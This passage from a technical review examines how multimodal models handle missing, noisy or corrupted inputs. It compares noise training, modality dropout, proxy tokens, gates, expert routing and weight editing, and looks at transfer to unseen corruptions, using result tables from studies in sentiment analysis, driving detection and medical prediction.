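*Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026) shows a network adjusting its weights in this way. The network receives sound as a waveform and as a spectrogram, which shows how the energy at each pitch changes over time. It was trained with noise added to one of the two inputs, and sometimes with an input replaced by zeros. With clean sound, the weights on both inputs stayed close to 0.5. Adding noise to the waveform from 0.6 seconds onward shifted weight toward the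 spectrogram, and damaging the spectrogram instead shifted weight toward the waveform. However, a noisy barn would degrade both inputs, so the test is better evidence that the weights respond to noise than that this helps in practice.

Without noise training, a model that weights its inputs by reliability can give an input more weight as it gets noisier. Palo and colleagues built a model that calculates a reliability weight between 0 and 1 for each input, but they didn't train it on corrupted data. They tested it on detecting an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and lab results. When they replaced the lab values with random numbers, the average weight for the lab results fell from 0.37 to 0.11, as it should. The weight for the ECG fell from 0.45 to 0.36 under moderate noise but rose to 0.51 under severe noise, even though the model's predictions got worse. The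 model had never trained on an ECG that noisy, so it hadn't learned to give such a signal less weight.

A developer can also train the quality estimate directly. Mai, Han and Hu (2026), in *Addressing Missing and Noisy Modalities in One Solution*, give each modality an estimator that outputs a score from 0 to 1. They train it to output 0 for a vector of pure random noise, and at least 0.95 for any input from which a single-input predictor gets the answer almost exactly right. Exact scores for inputs between these extremes are hard to specify, so they train the estimator only to rank them. One weakness is that an undamaged input can still lead to a wrong prediction, for example when a speaker is being sarcastic.

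Estimating reliability seems to help in driving as well. Mohan's model gives less weight to unreliable camera features. Sensor failures lowered its panoptic quality by 1.2 points, compared with about 5 points for another fusion model.

### Damage that looks normal

Training on grain and blur doesn't help a model recognize damage that leaves no trace in the input. For example, a frozen GPS reading looks exactly like the reading from a parked car. In Hosseini and colleagues' tests, freezing the position was the most harmful GPS fault for the model trained on undamaged data. Their noise-trained model did better, but it can't have detected the frozen position from the GPS data alone. It must have compared the position with the camera and LiDAR data or learned to rely less on GPS in general.

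*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests an extreme case by replacing an item's image, sound or text with that of another item. Each replacement is a clean input, so a quality estimator that examines one modality at a time has no basis for giving it a low score. Only a comparison between the inputs can reveal the swap. For items with all three inputs replaced, human annotators judged in about 98% of cases that the model should decline to answer.

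If a developer added such swaps to the training data and kept the original labels, a model that couldn't detect them would, like the fixed weights in the table above, learn to rely less on the swapped modality in every example, including the clean ones.

Noise can also interfere with learning. *Geometry of Uncertainty* (2026) trained four existing methods on noisy observations from a simulated one-legged robot, and concluded that this training was unnecessary and could be harmful. The robot learns by trial and error, so it generates its own training data. Perhaps noise makes it move badly early on, which gives it fewer useful examples.

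### Missing and noisy language in sentiment analysis

An older study, *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Hazarika, Li and colleagues, 2022), tested a mixture of noise and dropout on five models that predict a speaker's sentiment from words, voice and facial expressions. It used two collections of short video clips, CMU-MOSI and the larger CMU-MOSEI, and damaged only the language input because language was the dominant modality.

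In most of the models, a language encoder first turns the words into a vector. To simulate missing language, the researchers set this vector to zero, and to simulate noise they added a random number with variance 1 to each of its values. In two of the models, they made these changes closer to the input. They tested each fault on 30% of the test clips. For the robust versions of the models, they removed the language from 15% of the training examples in each batch and added noise to another 15%. The table gives the fall in F1 score, in points, without and with this training:

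| Model | MOSI, language missing | MOSI, language noisy | MOSEI, language missing | MOSEI, language noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISA | 11.5 → 11.7 | 10.0 → 10.1 | 8.5 → 8.4 | 8.3 → 0.2 |
| BBFN | 10.6 → 7.3 | 8.6 → 0.2 | 10.6 → 7.9 | 9.6 → 0.2 |
| Self-MM | 11.7 → 9.7 | 8.4 → 0.6 | 9.0 → 6.9 | 9.5 → 1.0 |
| MMIM | 9.4 → 10.5 | 9.6 → 8.9 | 8.2 → 6.6 | 9.2 → 4.4 |
| MulT | 12.2 → 9.6 | 9.0 → 6.1 | 6.6 → 7.0 | 8.0 → 0.0 |

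On average, the training reduced the loss from noisy language by about 65%, from 9.0 to 3.2 points, but reduced the loss from missing language by only 13%, from 9.8 to 8.5. This is probably because a noisy vector still contains much of what the person said, and the model can learn to extract it. When language is missing, the vector is all zeros, so the model has to rely on voice and face, which probably reveal much less about sentiment in these clips.

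The averages include the 70% of test clips that the researchers left unchanged, so an overall fall of 9.8 points means a fall of roughly 33 points on the affected clips. Since the clean scores were between 82 and 86, the models were close to guessing on clips without language, and the training barely changed that.

Hazarika and colleagues conclude that making the models robust did not reduce their accuracy on clean data. The average loss was small, at 0.4 points, but MMIM lost 1.4 points on MOSI and 1.7 on MOSEI. The tests also used the same kind of noise that the models had met in training. Adding random numbers to a vector is a poor imitation of typos or a bad transcript, so the near-perfect recoveries in the table may not carry over to real text. Because every robust model in the table trained on both kinds of damage, the results don't show how much each contributed.

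### Noise training, dropout and both together

Separating the effects of training on partial damage and on missing modalities requires training copies of one model on each alone and on both together. *TSMD* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison, although its partial damage consists of blank moments instead of noise. The model uses a video's images, sound and transcript, each supplied as one vector per second, to predict which parts viewers replay most.

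The researchers trained three versions of the model. For the first, they set 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the seconds in every stream of a video to zero, choosing the seconds separately for each stream. For the second, they used modality dropout, removing one whole stream from 75% of the videos. The third combined the two methods, applying each to 37.5% of the videos. All three versions received complete videos 25% of the time.

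The scores below are for MoSu, a dataset of 52,678 videos. They measure how well the model finds the most replayed 15% of five-second segments, on a 100-point scale:

| Training | Complete videos | Half of each stream blank | One stream missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete videos only | 44.8 | 38.1 | 38.9 |
| Blank seconds | 45.7 | 45.2 | 42.3 |
| Modality dropout | 45.9 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| Both | 45.9 | 45.3 | 43.1 |

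Each kind of training worked best against the fault it simulated but also helped against the other. The model trained on both faults scored within 0.3 points of the better model trained on only one in both tests, even though it trained on each fault half as often. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, Mr. HiSum, with smaller differences.

The first row isn't a fair baseline, because the other three versions also used a new loss function that rewards correct ranking. With this loss and no damage in training, the model scored 45.7 on complete videos, so the loss accounts for most of the improvement in that column. It explains little of the robustness, because even with the old loss, training on blank seconds reduced the drop caused by blanking half of each stream from 6.7 points to less than 0.5.

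The version trained with modality dropout had a larger gap on blank seconds (2.7 points) than the version trained on blank seconds had on missing streams (1.0 point). The number of surviving streams may explain this. When half of each stream is blank, 37.5% of the seconds have only one stream left and 12.5% have none. The modality dropout version always had at least two streams in training, so half of the seconds in this test had fewer streams than any of its training examples.

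A blank second is also easy to recognize because all its values are zero. The model doesn't need to estimate how much to rely on a degraded input, which is the main difficulty with real noise. The study therefore provides good evidence for training on both partial and complete losses, but only indirect evidence about blur or grain.

Hosseini and colleagues used more realistic damage. With all sensors working, their model chose the best beam 48% of the time when trained without damage, 50% when trained with dropout, and 49% when trained with dropout and corruption, so neither kind of damage training reduced accuracy on clean data. When the LiDAR was missing and the camera image was blurred, training with both dropout and corruption raised accuracy by 32 percentage points compared with training without damage. However, the researchers tested the two versions trained with damage only on the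 kinds of damage each had trained on. They never tested the dropout-only version on blurred images, so the gain could come from dropout, corruption or both.

Results from Palo and colleagues suggest that modality dropout alone does little to protect against corrupted inputs. In predicting in-hospital deaths, a model trained with modality dropout had an average AUROC of 0.775 with missing inputs, compared with 0.754 for a simple fusion model trained only on complete data. With corrupted inputs, the two models scored 0.850 and 0.847, each about 0.013 below its score on clean inputs. SB-BEVFusion's low score in fog is consistent with this.

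A complete comparison would also need a version trained on realistic corruption without dropout. Researchers would have to train every version on the same share of clean examples and test each one on both missing and corrupted inputs.

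## Whether reconstruction, routing and model editing beat simple dropping

Modality dropout trains one model to predict from whatever inputs remain. The main alternatives add a mechanism for handling missing or damaged inputs. Some reconstruct the missing features, some block the damaged input, some route the example to a part of the model trained for that case, and some edit the model's weights after training. Several of these methods also use modality dropout in training, so a fair test has to compare them with a model that uses dropout alone, not just with one that has no protection.

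### Rebuilding the missing features

Many transformer encoders have a class token, an extra vector that summarizes the whole input. Reza, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens*, add another vector to each encoder, called a proxy token. The proxy in the text encoder draws only on the text, but it learns to approximate the class token of the image encoder. The proxy in the image encoder does the reverse. The training loss is

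L = L_task + 0.2 · [MSE(p_T, c_I) + MSE(p_I, c_T)],

where c_I and c_T are the class tokens for image and text, p_T and p_I are the proxies computed from text and image, and MSE is the mean squared difference. With both inputs present, the model adds the two class tokens and classifies the sum. If the image is missing, it uses p_T in place of c_I. Training includes modality dropout, so the classifier also learns to work with the proxies.

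Features rebuilt from the remaining inputs add no evidence about the case, as the data processing inequality implies. Rebuilding can still help by putting the existing evidence where the model uses it. In the earlier example of two identical sensors, a model that gives the first sensor a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0 predicts a distance of zero when the first sensor fails. Copying the second sensor's reading into the first slot corrects the prediction, even though that reading was already available.

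If one reading is a copy of another, it does not reduce the error, but a model trained on independent readings will count the same evidence twice and be as confident as if it had two independent readings.

Reza and colleagues compared proxies with dropout on MM-IMDb, a dataset for predicting film genres from images and text. With every image missing, the model with proxies scored 32.06 F1 points higher than one trained with neither proxies nor modality dropout, but only 11.55 points higher than one trained with modality dropout alone, so dropout accounts for about 20 of the 32 points.

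It is less clear that the other 11.55 points come from imitating the missing input. Reza and colleagues also trained versions that kept the proxy token but removed the two matching terms from the loss. On UPMC Food-101, which has photos and text about 101 kinds of food, this lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 73.1% when text was missing and from 85.3% to 84.3% when images were missing. On AVE, a set of video clips with sound, accuracy fell by 0.4 or 1.8 points, depending on which input was missing, and each test clip accounts for 0.25 points. If MM-IMDb is similar, much of the benefit may come simply from having an extra trained vector when an input is missing.

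The proxies helped with most film genres. Without text, though, scores for short films and documentaries fell slightly, probably because the images contain too little information to identify these genres.

### Shutting out a failed input

In *M3F-UAV*, Gao, Ying and colleagues (2026) built a gate for a model that locates a drone and chooses a radio beam for it. The model's inputs are color images, depth maps, LiDAR scans and measurements of the radio channel. For each input, a small classifier labels the encoder's features as normal or failed. The gate removes failed inputs before fusion, so a corrupted modality becomes a missing one. The model can handle missing modalities because its pretraining included modality dropout.

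The table shows how often the model chose the best beam, averaged over four simulated city scenes. With all inputs working, it did so 89.2% of the time.

| Failed input | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Color image | 53.6% | 81.9% |
| Depth map | 52.0% | 84.7% |
| LiDAR | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| Radio channel | 39.7% | 78.3% |

These faults were easy to detect. Gao and colleagues blacked out the images and depth maps and added heavy noise to the other inputs, one input at a time, after training the classifiers on the same kinds of failure. The averages with the gate are identical to those of versions fine-tuned without the failed input, which suggests that the gate caught essentially every fault. But if the gated system used those fine-tuned versions, some of the gain came from fine-tuning.

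A gate in real use will sometimes reject a good input. Rejecting a good image lowers accuracy by 7.3 points here (89.2 − 81.9), and catching a failed one raises it by 28.4. If images fail 1% of the time and every failure is caught, the gate raises average accuracy only if it rejects fewer than about 3.9% of good images.

A gate also discards whatever information a damaged input still has. In the earlier example of a dirty sensor, ignoring the sensor was better than keeping its original weight, but worse than reducing that weight.

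### Sending each object to an expert

MoME, a camera-LiDAR detector that Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, chooses which sensors to use for each possible object. It starts with a set of queries, which are vectors tied to positions around the car. A router examines the camera and LiDAR features near each position and sends the query to a decoder that uses the cameras, one that uses the LiDAR, or one that uses both. If the LiDAR loses part of its view, the detector can rely on the cameras there and on both sensors elsewhere.

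Park and colleagues first trained the three decoders on complete data, summing their losses. They then froze the decoders and trained the router, dropping the cameras in a third of the examples and the LiDAR in another third. The router learned to choose the decoder for the remaining sensor, or the one for both sensors if neither was missing.

The closest comparison is CMT, a detector with a similar design but a single decoder. Its training also drops whole sensors at random. The scores are in mAP:

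| Condition | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| No LiDAR | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| No cameras | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| LiDAR view limited to 120 degrees | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Mud on the cameras | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| LiDAR reduced to 4 beams | 54.9 | 55.0 |

Without LiDAR, several detectors in the same comparison scored zero or nearly zero, while CMT scored 38.3 and MoME scored 4.2 points higher than CMT. The gain from those detectors to CMT is much larger than the gain from CMT to MoME, although CMT differs from those detectors in more than its training. MoME adds little computation, raising the time per prediction from 270 to 274 milliseconds.

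The router contributed most when the LiDAR view was narrowed, sending 62% of the queries to the camera decoder. When the router instead used features from the whole scene, the model kept an average of 74.1% of its clean mAP under faults, compared with 80.5% for the full version and 78.4% for CMT. So the benefit of routing depends on judging each location separately.

When a whole sensor is missing, choosing a decoder is easy, so MoME's lead may come from its training rather than its router. The paper describes the decoders as sharing weights. If all three do, the first stage amounts to training one decoder on every combination of inputs, much as Gu and colleagues did with CT scans and patient data. Training CMT with the same loss but no router would show how much the router adds.

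Routing did little in bad weather. In fog, MoME's router sent 99% of queries to the decoder that uses both sensors, compared with 94% in clean conditions. MoME still scored 1.6 points higher than CMT in fog, but that gain can't come from avoiding a bad sensor.

### Editing the trained weights

Geodesic Unlearning changes a model after training. As an earlier section described, Sui and colleagues found that joint training rotates the strongest input directions of the layers where text and image interact. Their method rotates these directions part of the way back, in four steps:

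1. Train a text-only model with the same architecture.
2. Select one layer of the joint model, favoring layers with large rotations and features that lean toward the wrong class when the model makes errors.
3. Split the layer's weight matrix into its eight strongest directions and a remainder: W = U Σ Vᵀ + R.
4. Rotate the input directions V three quarters of the way toward those of the text-only model, then put the matrix back together with U, Σ and R unchanged.

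An angle of 16° between the two models thus shrinks to 4°. Sui and colleagues prove that the rotation follows the shortest path, so no other rotation of the same size brings the directions closer to the text-only model's. The proof covers only angles, so it doesn't guarantee better predictions.

They compared the edit with two kinds of training on SNLI-VE. One is the retraining described earlier, which uses each example both with its image and with a blank one. The other is LoRA, which here adds a small set of trainable weights to the selected layer and trains them on examples without images. The table gives changes in F1 points relative to the original joint model:

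| Model | Remedy | Without image | With image | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | Full and missing inputs | +13.57 | −0.94 | 2,592 s | 14.0 GiB |
| Cross-attention | Geodesic Unlearning | +8.06 | −0.11 | 2,146 s | 5.2 GiB |
| Cross-attention | LoRA | +6.02 | −1.62 | 1,812 s | 2.1 GiB |
| CLIP with averaging | Full and missing inputs | +2.16 | −1.40 | 2,581 s | 3.7 GiB |
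| CLIP with averaging | Geodesic Unlearning | +1.43 | −0.97 | 2,004 s | 3.1 GiB |
| CLIP with averaging | LoRA | +1.03 | −3.66 | 1,910 s | 4.4 GiB |
| BLIP-2 | Full and missing inputs | +4.41 | −0.53 | 3,080 s | 32.9 GiB |
| BLIP-2 | Geodesic Unlearning | +0.01 | +0.01 | 2,852 s | 25.0 GiB |
| BLIP-2 | LoRA | +0.26 | −0.68 | 2,001 s | 16.9 GiB |

For the cross-attention model, the edit takes about five minutes, and the rest of the 2,146 seconds is spent training the text-only model. These times assume that a joint model already exists. A developer without one would have to train it first, which would make editing the slower choice.

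The better remedy depends on how often images are missing. By the earlier formula, and treating F1 as if it averaged like accuracy, editing the cross-attention model improves the overall score once more than 1.3% of cases lack an image. Training on full and missing inputs becomes better than editing at about 13%. Doing both is better still, gaining 13.74 points when images are missing and losing only 0.13 when they are present. On CLIP and BLIP-2, however, adding the edit to this training recovered no more performance when images were missing.

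Editing had almost no effect on BLIP-2. Sui and colleagues suggest that in such models the dependence on images is spread over more of the network, so changing one layer does little. On the photo questions of A-OKVQA, the edit raised accuracy without images by 2.13 points but lowered accuracy with images by 3.39 points.

The edit recovers about half of the cross-attention model's 15.5-point shortfall against the text-only model on SNLI-VE. This is some evidence that the rotated weights cause part of the shortfall, which the correlation between angles and gaps could not show. In one control experiment, Sui and colleagues moved the same directions toward the same target by linear interpolation. This raised the score without images only from 66.35 to 66.84, compared with 74.41 for the geodesic edit. It is hard to see why the scores differ by more than seven points, because according to their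 formulas, the two edits rotate each direction by nearly the same amount. The difference is a few hundredths of a degree for an angle of 16° and never exceeds about 4°.

Many predictions may lie so close to the model's decision threshold that a slight change flips them. Adjusting the threshold for cases without images would be a useful control and take almost no effort.

Sui and colleagues also tested three earlier methods on the cross-attention model. Without images on SNLI-VE, SMIL, which rebuilds the missing features, scored 72.20. Flex-MoE, which routes cases to experts, scored 70.74, and DyMo, which chooses among recovered inputs for each case, scored 61.30. Training on both full and missing inputs scored 79.92. On Hateful Memes and IU-XRay, all three methods did worse than the unmodified joint model. The methods were designed for systems with more modalities, where more information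 remains when one is missing.

### A simple baseline against 19 methods

Researchers who introduce a method usually choose the conditions for comparing it with others. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) instead rebuilt 19 published methods and tested them under one protocol. Their nine datasets have 2,199 to 488,131 examples and 2 to 23 modalities. Five cover emotion or sentiment in video clips, and four contain medical data.

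On each dataset, every method used the same encoders and the same five-fold cross-validation, with no person in more than one fold. The baseline, SimBaMM, passes the features of all available modalities through an ordinary transformer. An attention mask excludes missing modalities, so the model needs no placeholders for them. The researchers tuned the baseline with 500 training runs and each other method with a further 100.

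Differences of up to one percentage point counted as ties. In the main comparison, no method had more than about a 30% probability of beating the baseline by more than one point.

Three of the methods, IMDer, MMP and ShaSpec, are designed for missing inputs. Rheude and colleagues compared them with the baseline at several missing rates on MIMIC Symile, which has lab results, chest X-rays and ECGs from intensive care patients. A missing rate of 15% means that 15% of the patients lack one input and another 15% lack two. None of the three methods reliably beat the baseline. IMDer, which rebuilds missing features with a diffusion model, took 14 times as long to train per epoch.

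This dataset makes it hard for any method to stand out. X-rays alone give an AUROC of 0.645, about the same as the baseline's 0.643 with all three inputs. ECGs alone give 0.496, no better than chance, so losing them barely lowers the AUROC.

Results with missing inputs were mixed on the other datasets. IMDer scored 4.6 points higher than the baseline on CREMA-D and 3.0 points higher on another hospital dataset, but 5.8 points lower on CH-SIMS, a set of Chinese video clips. Across all nine datasets, it scored about the same on average as the better version of the baseline.

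The study doesn't test modality dropout. Rheude and colleagues decided before training which inputs each example would lack, whereas dropout draws a new combination each time an example is used. They also acknowledge that they may have favored the baseline by starting every method from settings that suited it. None of the four main methods in this section is among the 19 methods tested.

The strongest evidence for a gain over simple dropping is the 11.55-point advantage of proxy tokens over modality dropout. Reza and colleagues fine-tuned all the models in that comparison in the same way, and in a separate test their scores on MM-IMDb varied by less than half a point between runs. Their comparisons with other published methods are less convincing. On Kinetics-Sounds without audio, the proxy model scored 85.8% and an earlier method, MLA, scored 51.0%, but the proxy model had 172 million parameters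 and MLA had 22 million. With both inputs, MMLoRA, which is about the same size as the proxy model, scored slightly higher.

Rheude and colleagues also found that some published gains depended on flawed tests. For two methods on CREMA-D, the original code included the same speakers in the training and test data, and used test scores to choose the final model. Correcting both problems lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 67.3% for one method and from 76.6% to 65.9% for the other. Other CREMA-D results may have the same weakness if they used the same split.

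### When the extra machinery pays

If a developer can retrain the model and only a few inputs can fail, training on both full and missing inputs is the best starting point. Keeping a second model is another simple option. The text-only model that Geodesic Unlearning requires as a reference scores 81.85 on SNLI-VE, while the edited joint model scores 74.41 without images. Software can easily detect a missing image and switch to the text-only model. The original joint model keeps its full score on cases with images, but the developer has to store two models.

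Editing makes more sense when a joint model already exists, retraining it is impractical and there is no room for a second model. It requires access to the weights and enough data to train the text-only reference. A developer who can use a model only through an online service can't edit it, but can add a gate that rejects bad inputs before they reach it.

Separate models become impractical as modalities are added, because each combination of inputs would need its own. A single model then has to accept any combination, but it may not need a complex design to do so. On the UK Biobank health data, which have 23 modalities and many natural gaps, IMDer, MMP, ShaSpec and the masked baseline all had an AUROC of about 0.80. MulT, which uses a separate transformer for each ordered pair of modalities, would have needed 506 of them and ran out of memory.

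Gates and routers are most useful for faults they can detect, such as a black image or a LiDAR with part of its view missing. A gate that checks each input separately would miss the calibration faults described earlier, because each sensor's data still look normal.

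## How far the training carries over to unseen corruptions

Most of the tests so far damaged or removed inputs in the same way as the training did. Faults in use will rarely match so closely. A developer who trains a detector on simulated fog also needs to know how it will do in heavier fog, in rain, or with a scratched lens. Researchers call it transfer when training on some faults improves results on others. There are four kinds:

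| Kind of transfer | Example in training | Example in the test |
|---|---|---|
| To higher severity | Light blur | Heavy blur |
| To another corruption type | Blur | Raindrops on the lens |
| From missing to noisy inputs | Photos removed | Photos with random noise |
| From simulated to real faults | Fog added by software | Recordings made in fog |

A model can handle one kind of unseen corruption and fail at another, and a single test often combines several kinds. If a detector trained on light simulated fog fails in a real snowstorm, the cause could be the greater severity, the different type of weather, or the difference between simulated and real conditions.

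### What a fair test requires

Researchers can train a model on some corruptions and test it on others, but a corruption left out of training may still resemble something the model was trained on. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found this with motion blur. They trained small image classifiers on pictures altered in simple ways, none of which was motion blur. Training with geometric changes, such as shifting the picture sideways, greatly reduced errors on motion-blurred pictures, while training with color changes didn't help. The training overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks much like motion blur.

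A fair test therefore holds out whole families of corruption. ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions fall into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), so a researcher could train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat this for each family. Corruptions from different families can still have similar effects, however. For the training schemes that Mintun and colleagues examined, glass blur behaved more like noise than like blur, probably because it scrambles pixels. Training on noise therefore partly prepares a model for glass blur, even if the training left out every blur.

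Test corruptions can also leak into training through tuning. If researchers choose the strength of their training noise by checking scores on the test corruptions, those corruptions are no longer unseen. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions, like ordinary data, into one set for training, a dissimilar set for choosing settings, and another held out for the final test.

A score on a held-out corruption also needs something to compare it with. Let S₀ be the score of a model trained only on clean data, S_other the score of a model trained on other corruptions, and S_same the score of a model trained on the test corruption itself. The share of the possible gain that transfers is

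(S_other − S₀) / (S_same − S₀).

Suppose a model scores 50% on blurred photos after clean training, 62% after training on noise and 80% after training on blur. Training on noise then provides 12 of the 30 points gained by training on blur, or 40%. Without the blur-trained model's score, we couldn't tell whether 12 points was most of the possible gain or a small part of it. For a joint model, it also helps to report the score with the damaged input removed, which shows whether the model would do better without that input.

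### What researchers learned from image classifiers

Researchers first studied transfer in single-input image classifiers, and the early results were discouraging. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. This training did not help the networks with uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, even though the two kinds of noise look quite similar to people.

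In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Evgenia Rusak and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength improved results on many corruptions not seen in training. The main exceptions were some blurs. They also introduced ANT, which learns a noise distribution that is especially hard for the classifier and then trains the classifier on it.

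Mintun and colleagues then tested ANT and several other training methods on new corruptions. They built 30, kept the ten that were least like those in ImageNet-C, and matched the difficulty of the two sets. They fixed this procedure before checking how the methods performed. A classifier with standard training made errors on 58.1% of the ImageNet-C pictures and 57.7% of the new ones. The table gives the reduction in these error rates, in percentage points:

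| Training method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on new corruptions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple changes) | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of changes) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |

Every method helped less on the new corruptions, and the one based on a single kind of noise kept the least of its benefit. The new corruptions probably weren't just harder, because five robust models that don't rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent drop.

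Some of the average gains also depended on very few corruptions. ANT cut the error rate on one new corruption, blue sample noise, from 68.6% to 35.8%. On the other nine, its average error rate was 55.9%, against 56.5% for standard training, and it did worse on six of them, sometimes only slightly. The ANT model came from its developers and used different training settings, so the small differences mean little. But it is fair to conclude that most of ANT's gain on the new set came from blue sample noise, which resembles the noise it trained on.

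### Similarity predicts transfer

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a classifier trained without the changes under study. Call its output g(x) for a picture x. For a change t, such as a blur or a shift, they computed

f(t) = average of [g(t(x)) − g(x)] over 100 pictures,

which describes how the change typically moves a picture in the network's feature space. They averaged f over samples of the test corruption and measured the distance from this average to the closest of 100,000 changes sampled from the training scheme. They call it the minimal sample distance.

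They then trained classifiers with all 512 combinations of nine simple changes. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6, so training on changes similar to a corruption usually meant fewer errors on it. Brightness was an exception. The measure also put blue sample noise far from ImageNet-C, even though it resembles one of the ImageNet-C noises.

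Using the closest sample rather than the average one matters because a few similar examples are enough. In one experiment, the training mixed impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, with motion blur. The error rate on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise had almost disappeared from the mix. Adding many dissimilar changes also did little harm. A broad mixture is therefore a better choice than a large amount of one corruption when a developer doesn't know which faults will occur. Similarity may also partly explain why web-trained models tolerated JPEG compression so well in VLM-RobustBench.

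### From missing inputs to noisy ones

A multimodal developer might hope that modality dropout also protects against noise, because a model that can work without an input should be able to cope with a bad one. Neverova and colleagues tested this on the quartered MNIST digits. They took the networks trained with and without ModDrop and added pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, to 50% of one or more quarters' area. Neither network had trained on noise as such. The table gives the error rates:

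| Noisy quarters | Ordinary dropout only | With ModDrop | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02% | 1.02% | 0% |
| One | 1.74% | 1.56% | 10% |
| Two | 2.93% | 2.43% | 17% |
| Three | 4.37% | 3.56% | 19% |
| Four | 7.27% | 6.42% | 12% |

When quarters were hidden, ModDrop had cut the error rate by 63% to 80%. The benefit really is smaller for noisy quarters, but these percentages exaggerate the gap, because both networks misread 1.02% of the digits even without damage, and no robustness training can be expected to fix those errors. With those errors subtracted, ModDrop removed 24% to 26% of the extra errors when one to three quarters were noisy, 14% when all four were, and 64% to 87% when quarters were hidden. With one noisy quarter, the networks differ by only 18 digits out of 10,000, which could be chance, though the larger differences in the other rows also favor ModDrop.

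Both networks had also trained with ordinary dropout, which set 20% of the individual pixels to zero. MNIST stores black as zero, so dropping a pixel turns it black, as pepper noise does. Both networks had in effect already trained on a milder version of the test, so ModDrop had less room to improve on the baseline.

The gesture data show the same pattern. With noise in one channel or in the video of both hands, ModDrop raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points. The largest gain was with noisy motion capture, where accuracy rose from 93.31% to 94.28%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to noise. When motion capture was missing, ModDrop recovered more than 90% of the lost accuracy.

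Training on missing inputs therefore helps with noisy ones, but only weakly. Pepper noise is also a favorable case, because it only erases parts of the digit. A network that has learned to read a digit from three quarters of the image can treat a half-erased quarter much like a hidden one. Noise that added false strokes would be a harder test, since a stroke in the wrong place can turn a 3 into an 8.

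### When a damaged input is worse than none

A missing input gives the model no evidence, while a damaged one can give it false evidence. The two sensors from the section on noise training show when this matters. Their error variances are 1 and 4, and the model gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If damage raises the first sensor's variance to v and the weights stay the same, the variance of the combined error is

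0.8² · v + 0.2² · 4 = 0.64v + 0.16.

If the first sensor is missing instead, a model that can switch to the second has an error variance of 4. A damaged first sensor therefore causes more error than a missing one when v exceeds 6.

This depends on the model having been trained to switch. A model that reads a missing first sensor as zero would predict a distance 80% too low, and almost any damaged reading would be better. Modality dropout makes a missing input much less harmful but does not reduce the 0.64v term, so the better it works, the more often a damaged input will be worse than a missing one.

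MoME, a detector trained with cameras or LiDAR dropped, did far worse with corrupted LiDAR than with none when *Repair Before You Fuse* reran it on nuScenes. It scored 71.19 mAP with clean inputs, 42.40 without LiDAR, and 10.82 under crosstalk, which adds false LiDAR points. The standard BEVFusion shows the reverse pattern, with a published score of 67.32 under crosstalk and zero without LiDAR. It's hard to know how much of this difference comes from the detectors, because the BEVFusion crosstalk score averages five severities while MoME's is for severity 2 only, and the simulated crosstalk may also differ between the two tests. MoME's crosstalk score is low enough that someone should check it with a single version of the corruption.

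In *Diversity through Bounded Agreement*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with radio signals. They used XRF55, a dataset of 55 everyday activities recorded by radar, Wi-Fi and RFID, which tracks movement through changes in the signals from small radio tags. At test time, they damaged one input by blanking part of its features, adding random noise or removing segments. Partly damaged RFID data could hurt the model's performance more than missing RFID data. They suggest that misleading signals interfere with fusion. They plot the result without giving numbers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

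RFID is the weakest of the three inputs even when clean. COMPASS, another system tested on these data, recognized 44% of activities from RFID alone, 77% from Wi-Fi and 89% from radar. Adding clean RFID data to Wi-Fi lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 74.6%, and adding it to radar and Wi-Fi lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%. If a model already gives a weak input too much weight, noise in that input can be expected to do further harm.

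Damaged input often does less harm than missing input, though. A half-blackened quarter of an MNIST image did much less harm than a hidden one, and a blurred video can still show what someone is doing. These results don't support a general rule that noise is worse than absence, or the reverse, so a developer has to measure both on the model in question.

### Repairing features under twenty corruptions

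*Repair Before You Fuse*, from September 2026, trains on simulated corruption but leaves the original detector unchanged. Its method, Boundary Feature Repair, adds small networks between the encoders and the fusion step. For camera features C, the repaired features are

C′ = C + γ · R(C),

where R is the repair network and γ is a set of trainable scales, one for each feature channel. The scales start at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as before. Training adjusts only the added parts, using the detector's ordinary loss on corrupted inputs. A similar part repairs the LiDAR features.

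The main test used Focals Conv-F, a camera-LiDAR detector, on KITTI-C, a driving benchmark with 20 corruptions at five severities. To train the camera repair, the researchers corrupted images with a probability of 0.8, drawing from 12 families of image corruption at severities 1 to 3. The scores are average precision (AP) for detecting cars, on a 100-point scale:

| Condition | Original detector | Camera repair only | Camera and LiDAR repair |
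|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.92 | 85.84 | 86.02 |
| Snow | 34.56 | 54.65 | 54.70 |
| Rain | 41.99 | 61.70 | 62.17 |
| Fog | 45.08 | 61.25 | 60.26 |
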